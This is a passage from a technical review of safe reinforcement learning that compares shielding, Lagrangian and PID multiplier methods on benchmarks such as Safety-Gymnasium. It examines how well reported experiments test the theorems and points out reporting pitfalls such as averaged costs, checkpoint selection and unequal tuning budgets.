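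With the neural critic learning during training, the shielded agent had 83 percent fewer violations than a Lagrangian baseline on the larger map and 80 percent fewer on the smaller one. These results are useful for evaluating the complete program. To assess the critic's accuracy, Ascari and colleagues rely on maps of its estimates, which mark the dangerous areas correctly. Because the simulator's rules are known, exact updates could also provide the true probabilities, which could be compared with each critic's estimates to calculate its error. On the larger map, this would require a table of at most 14,792 entries.

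### When the task changes along with the algorithm

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a tabular and a deep version of another shield. The shield lets the task policy act only if a backup policy could then keep the risk of ever breaking a safety rule within a small budget. The rule may depend on past events, so the tabular version adds a memory of them to the state. This version stores both policies as tables. It either computes the risk from transition probabilities, which are known or estimated by counting, or learns the risk directly.

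The convergence theorem for the tabular version requires shrinking step sizes and a known horizon within which excessive risk becomes apparent. When the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee is a definite number that an experiment can contradict. In tests with ten seeds, the measured safety probability reached the guaranteed level on almost all tasks, with exceptions mainly in larger state spaces. On a media-streaming task, the required safety probability was 0.96 and the measured one was 0.951, with a reported uncertainty of 0.009. This shortfall is too small to count against the theorem. The experiments may also differ from the theorem's setting, because Goodall and Belardinelli describe a practical rule that adjusts the risk budget during an episode, while the theorem fixes the budgets in advance.

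The guarantee for transition probabilities estimated from counts is much harder to test. With 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10 steps, an error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, it requires about 900 million visits to every state-action pair, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee therefore cannot explain good results from a shorter run.

The deep version replaces the tables with neural policies and the transition probabilities with DreamerV3, a method that learns a compact model of the environment from images. A network predicts violations, and the program estimates risk by averaging over simulated futures instead of calculating it exactly. The recurrent network also has to learn the memory that the tabular version adds explicitly. The safety guarantee carries over only if the learned model is accurate enough.

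Goodall and Belardinelli tested the deep version on the Atari game Seaquest with five seeds, and on robot tasks with camera images. In Seaquest, it earned more reward than the compared methods and had a low violation rate. One of the two safety rules was a weak test, because unconstrained DreamerV3 also seldom broke it. The tabular experiments used grid worlds and other small problems, so both the task and the algorithm changed between experiments, and either could explain a difference in safety. Running the deep version on one of the grid worlds would separate the two effects, because the true risk of every action there can be computed and compared with the learned model's prediction.

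## Testing the neural-network version on benchmarks

On a robot task with continuous states, nobody knows the best feasible return, so experimenters cannot measure the optimality gap. They can still measure the constraint violation, because they know the limit and can estimate a policy's cost by running it for enough episodes.

Comparing methods on a benchmark can give a lower bound on the gap between a program's return and the optimum. If another method finds a policy that stays within the limit and earns 10 more, the gap is at least 10. Every method may have missed a better policy, so comparisons never give an upper bound or show that a program has reached the optimum. The Lagrangian dual would give an upper bound, but only if the program found the exact best response to some multiplier, which neural training does not ensure.

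### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

In 2019, CPO kept to the cost limit less reliably than Lagrangian methods on the 18 Safety Gym tasks. The obstacles include hazardous areas and fragile vases. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the usual limit of 25 allows unsafe contact on 2.5 percent of the steps in a 1,000-step episode.

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the suite after support for its link to the physics engine ended in 2021. They added two robots, a pair of robotic hands, multi-agent tasks and tasks with camera images. In the new Circle task, the robot earns reward by moving along a circle but incurs a cost when it leaves a permitted zone. In the velocity tasks, a walking or swimming robot should move forward as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. They also adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them from shaking, so scores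 from the two suites are not directly comparable.

The SafePO library contains 16 algorithms, which its developers tested on 54 environments. On the six single-agent velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98 percent less cost and 45 percent less reward than unconstrained PPO. The cost reduction is so large mostly because unconstrained PPO's cost averaged almost 30 times the limit. A method that landed exactly on the limit would have cut the cost by 97 percent.

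Both the constraint itself and imperfect training reduce reward, and other methods in the same experiment help to separate the two causes. On the Swimmer task, PPO-Lagrangian earned 57 percent of PPO's reward and slightly exceeded the limit, while PPO with a PID multiplier earned 91 percent and stayed within it. With the best compliant method on each of the six tasks, the average loss is 35 percent. Apart from noise, at least 10 of the 45 percentage points therefore come from the algorithm rather than the constraint.

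### Oscillation, and two meanings of "safer"

Ji and colleagues found pronounced oscillations on the navigation tasks, which are highly random, and little difference between methods on the velocity tasks. Randomness may make oscillation worse, but the two groups of tasks also differ in their robots and cost functions. Moskovitz and colleagues built their Oscillating Control Suite because a method designed to prevent oscillation can show little improvement on tasks that hardly cause any.

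The study compared methods by sorting the costs recorded during training into bands from "strongly safe" to "strongly unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training in both the strongly safe and strongly unsafe bands than CPO, which the study classes as a projection method. Adding a PID rule to the Lagrangian method reduced the time in the strongly unsafe band and increased the share of safe results.

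The methods rank differently on final cost. Of the 20 navigation tasks in the paper's main results table, PPO-Lagrangian finished above the limit on 6, the PID version on 11 and CPO on 12. A method can oscillate less and still settle above the limit, so researchers need to report both the size of the oscillations and the final cost.

Averaging over tasks can also hide violations. The paper states that all the safe algorithms kept their average costs within the limit on the velocity tasks. This is true of each algorithm's average over the six tasks, but TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on Humanoid was 2.38 times the limit. Low costs on the other tasks brought its average down to 0.98 times the limit.

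The results also depend on who wrote the code. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO-Lagrangian on the Humanoid task with the same limit:

| Implementation | Reward relative to PPO | Cost relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 0.72 | 2.38 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Safety Starter Agents | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The first program exceeds the limit, the second solves the task within the limit, and the third barely learns the task. Anyone comparing a theorem with "TRPO-Lagrangian" results therefore needs to know which program produced them.

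### A sweep over fixed multipliers

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) constructed a substitute for the missing optimum by training PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with the Point robot and four with speed limits, and trained ten seeds per multiplier for 35 million steps each.

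Each multiplier gives one average return and cost, measured over the last 5 percent of training. Plotting return against cost for all 25 multipliers gives an estimate of the Pareto frontier, the highest return attainable at each cost. To judge another method at a cost limit of 25, the user compares its return with the curve's return at a cost of 25. The whole study, including the comparisons below, took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours.

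Return and cost both fell as the multiplier rose, except over small stretches on Push and Hopper where the return increased. The multiplier at which the cost fell to 25 varied from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button. For a limit of 10, these values rose to 2.24 and 7.95. A multiplier tuned for one task or limit is therefore unlikely to suit another.

The slope of the frontier shows how much return the agent loses when the limit is tightened. On Circle, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so a limit of 150 hardly restricts the agent. On Button, the slope is almost constant. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or three limits from regions with different slopes, such as 15 and 40 for Goal, or 5 and 400 for Ant. None of their recommended limits is the usual 25.

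### What the sweep can stand in for

The sweep consists of real policies, so its returns are attainable, but the true frontier may be higher. In a small test on Circle, Spoor and colleagues repeated the sweep with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that reuses old data, and got a less favourable curve. The frontier from a sweep therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the task.

The proof of strong duality showed that the best return is a concave function of the cost limit, so the true frontier never gets steeper as the limit loosens. But the estimated curve for Hopper is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steeper again. At least some of the policies in the middle are therefore not the best available, unless noise in the averages explains the later steepening.

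The user can improve the reference curve by adding mixtures of the trained policies. On Hopper, policies trained with an automatic multiplier and a limit of 25 had a return of 1,683 and a cost of 24.5. Policies trained with a fixed multiplier for a limit of 400 had a return of 1,980 and a cost of 429. Choosing from the second group with probability 0.93, and otherwise from the first, gives an expected cost of about 400 and an expected return of about 1,960. Mixtures also fill the gaps that a fixed multiplier leaves when its best response jumps between extremes, as in the two-state problem.

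Loosening the limit can never lower the optimal return, which provides another check without extra experiments. On Ant, the automatic multiplier achieved a return of 3,387 with a limit of 25 but only 2,727 with a limit of 400. The policies trained with the limit of 25 also satisfy the looser one, so the return at 400 is at least 660 below the optimum. Its standard error is about 330, so noise could account for part of the shortfall.

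The multipliers in the sweep are not the Lagrange multipliers of a theorem. Like Stooke and colleagues, Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. If g and q are the gradients of return and cost, the policy moves in the direction

(1/(1 + m)) g − (m/(1 + m)) (‖g‖/‖q‖) q.

The lengths of the two parts are in the ratio 1 to m, so they can cancel only when m = 1. With exact gradients and small steps, any m below 1 would keep raising the return until g vanished, and any m above 1 would keep lowering the cost until one of the gradients vanished. The experiments reached intermediate trade-offs probably because the estimated gradients are noisy, and noise contributes to their measured lengths. The policies are still valid reference points, but the optimal multiplier m* in a proof can't be inferred from a multiplier of 2.31 in the sweep.

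### Automatic updates against the sweep

Spoor and colleagues then chose a multiplier from the sweep for each task and limit and compared it with two automatic rules, gradient ascent and PID. Each cell gives the average return over ten seeds, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | Limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
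| Circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
| Button | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 (11.9) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
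| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (429) | 1,683 (358) | 1,713 (347) |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410) | 3,400 (382) | 4,089 (418) |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506) | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) |

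Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best and that the ranking depends on the cost limit. Among the methods whose average cost was within the limit, gradient ascent had the highest return in seven of the 16 settings, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining setting, Goal with a limit of 25, no method met the limit. On Button and Push, gradient ascent did best at a limit of 10 and PID did best at 25, so a paper that tested only one of these limits could have recommended either rule, depending on which limit it used.

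The fixed multiplier is a less reliable reference than the frontier. Its average cost was within the limit in only nine settings. On Circle at 25, the chosen multiplier gave a cost of 4.8, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to smoothing in the estimated curve. On Ant at 25, the average return was −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so at least one run must have failed badly. For Hopper at 400, the chosen multiplier was 0.07, outside the range of the sweep.

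The comparison also provides little evidence about PID control. The tested rule had no derivative term and used K_P = K_I = 0.0001, so its proportional term only doubles the weight of the latest violation. When Stooke and colleagues obtained a steady multiplier with K_I = 0.001, their K_P was hundreds of times larger than K_I. The gradient ascent rule has a step size of 0.035, which is 350 times the tested rule's K_I, so under the published formulas the experiment mainly compares a multiplier that changes quickly with one that changes slowly.

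The result on Goal at a limit of 10 fits this explanation. The fixed multiplier had to be 4.67 there. The PID multiplier started at 1 and would have reached that value only if violations had averaged about 21 over the 1,750 training epochs. The PID run finished at a cost of 27.5, so its accumulated violation was still growing. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one PID setting and recommend a broader search.

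### Tracking a theorem's own quantities

Some theorems bound quantities that an experiment can measure even when the optimum is unknown. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) study such a case in *SafeExplorer*. Their agent has a separate recovery policy that takes over whenever the robot leaves a region defined as safe and tries to return it to an upright position. The training data therefore come from both policies, and the agent might perform worse without the recovery policy.

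Let J_mix be the return with recovery available and J the return of the agent alone. The theorem states that

|J − J_mix| ≤ 2 r_max β / (1 − γ)²,

where r_max bounds the reward per step and β is the discounted share of time the agent would spend outside the safe region if it acted alone. The two policies behave identically inside the region, so only the time outside can cause a difference.

During training, the agent never acts alone, so β can't be measured from the ordinary training data. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recorded the recovery rate α, the share of training steps on which the recovery policy was in control. After every fourth policy update, they also ran five episodes with recovery switched off to estimate J, and plotted the gap throughout training. They measured β directly on the finished policies, with 20 episodes for each of ten seeds. With r_max = 10 and γ = 0.99, the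 bound is 200,000β.

| Robot | J_mix | J | Recovery rate α | Measured β | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0.000 | 0 by construction | No test possible |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0.000 | 0.00024 | 48 |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 6,400 |

The gap is close to zero on the two robots that no longer need the recovery policy, and 584 on the four-legged Go1, which still uses it on about 5 percent of steps. Early in training, when the safe region was small, the gap on Go1 was about 1,750. These results are consistent with the theorem, in which the gap depends on time spent outside the safe region, but three robots are too few to show that the gap is proportional to that time.

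The numerical comparison is less convincing. With rewards of at most 10 and γ = 0.99, a discounted return cannot exceed 1,000, so the returns in the table must be undiscounted totals. The same argument applied to undiscounted episodes of 1,000 steps gives a bound of 2 × 10 × 1,000² × β, or 20 million times β. For Ant, this is 4,800 instead of 48, so the inequality still holds, but the margin grows from a factor of about 5 to about 500. For Go1, the corrected bound is 640,000, far larger than any possible difference between two returns.

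The recovery rate α can also be a misleading substitute for β. Suppose a robot leaves the safe region once, halfway through an episode, and the recovery policy brings it back within ten steps. Then α is 0.01, but β could be 0.5 if the robot would never return by itself. Daneshmand and colleagues treat α as a diagnostic, not an upper bound, and their direct measurements on saved policies are a better test.

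Primal-dual programs allow a similar check without extra training runs. Under gradient ascent, the earlier bound limits the sum of the violations to the multiplier's total rise divided by its step size. The training log contains both sides of this bound, so a user can check it after every epoch. If the bound fails, the program updates its multiplier in some other way, for example with Adam.

### When the average complies but the policies do not

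Suppose two training runs produce policies with costs of 0 and 50, and the limit is 25. Their average cost is exactly 25, so they would appear to meet the limit in a table of averages. But a user would deploy only one of them, and one has twice the allowed cost while the other may have given up reward by being too cautious.

The HalfCheetah result at a limit of 400 seems to be a real example. The fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284 and counts as the best compliant method there, but the standard deviation over ten runs was 428. If costs lie between 0 and 1,000, the standard deviation of ten runs with that average can't be much above 475. The simplest explanation is that about three runs far exceeded the limit while the others had almost no cost, which are the two extremes a fixed multiplier tends to produce.

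Average costs in other recent work raise the same suspicion. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) tests a method that steers the policy toward nearby actions with lower predicted cost, using five training seeds per method and 100 evaluation episodes per trained policy. With a cost limit of 25, the SAC-Lagrangian baseline had a cost of 17.1 ± 34.1 on Hopper. These numbers could come from one policy with a cost of about 85 and four with no cost, or from five similar policies that each had a cost of about 85 in one episode out of five and no cost in the rest. In the first case, one training run in five failed, while in the second, every policy meets the constraint on its expected cost. Reporting each seed separately would show which explanation is correct.

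The share of final policies within the limit is therefore more informative than the average cost, although a few seeds cannot establish reliability. If five out of five runs comply, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If ten out of ten comply, it could be as high as 26 percent. Daneshmand and colleagues use a similar measure for reward. They report how many seeds reach a fixed level of performance and count the rest as failures.

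Even ten-seed averages can vary a lot. Daneshmand and colleagues ran the same version of SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah in two separate batches of ten seeds. The average return was 3,855 in one batch and 4,770 in the other.

### Which policy, which cost and which budget

Many benchmark numbers are averages over training rather than measurements of the final policy. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, the last 5 percent of training covers more than 80 epochs. If a policy's cost swings between 0 and 50 during this period, the average can be 25 in every run. This average measures something close to average-iterate convergence, so it cannot confirm a last-iterate theorem. In *SGPC*, Liu and colleagues run the finished policies on new episodes, which fits such a theorem better.

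Reporting the best checkpoint makes an oscillating method look even better, because a policy saved at the right point in the oscillation will have a good return and an acceptable cost. Noise in the cost estimates adds to the problem. Suppose 20 saved policies all have a true cost of 28, the standard deviation of the cost per episode is 25, and the user measures each policy over 100 episodes. Each policy then has a 12 percent chance of measuring 25 or less, and the chance that at least one appears to comply is 91 percent. Running the chosen policy again on new episodes removes the bias from selecting on noisy estimates.

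When an agent learns on real equipment, results should report constraint cost during training separately. SafeExplorer had 21 to 255 times fewer training falls than PPO on its three robots, but those figures exclude the falls that happened while its recovery policy was learning. Counting all of those falls against a single training run lowers the reduction from 255 to 21 times on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2 times on Ant and from 21 to 2.8 times on Go1.

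The choice of cost signal also affects the result. Daneshmand and colleagues trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with a cost of 1 per fall and a limit of 0.05 per episode. Both methods stayed within the limit on HalfCheetah but exceeded it on the other robots, with CPO reaching 19 times the limit on Go1. When the cost instead counted steps outside the safe region, both methods met their limit on Ant, but the robot still fell more than 8,000 times during training. A fall ends the episode, so an agent that falls early may have less time to accumulate this cost and can meet the limit despite falling.

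Liu and colleagues highlight the lowest costs in their tables, but in a CMDP, lowering the cost further once it is below the limit is not in itself an improvement. On the Point robot's Goal task, where the limit was 25, the competing method CVPO had an average return of 26.8 at a cost of 24.9, while the two SGPC versions had returns of 25.6 and 23.3 at costs of 12.6 and 9.6. CVPO therefore had the best average return within the limit, although its cost is too close to the limit to be sure that it complies.

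Equal tuning budgets matter as much here as on small problems. Daneshmand and colleagues tried five weights for the part of SafeExplorer that imitates successful recoveries. On HalfCheetah, the weights produced between 33 and 236 falls, and they kept the one that produced 33. They argue that poor tuning does not explain the failures of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but they describe only one configuration of these methods for each cost signal. A search over limits and multiplier step sizes would test their argument.

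Equal training time can also favour one side. Liu and colleagues trained all methods for 1 million steps on some tasks and 3 million on others. They acknowledge that CPO and CUP, which discard old data after each update, were still improving on several tasks when training stopped. Ray and colleagues trained CPO for at least 10 million steps in 2019. The shorter comparison shows which method learns faster from limited data, but not where CPO would have converged.
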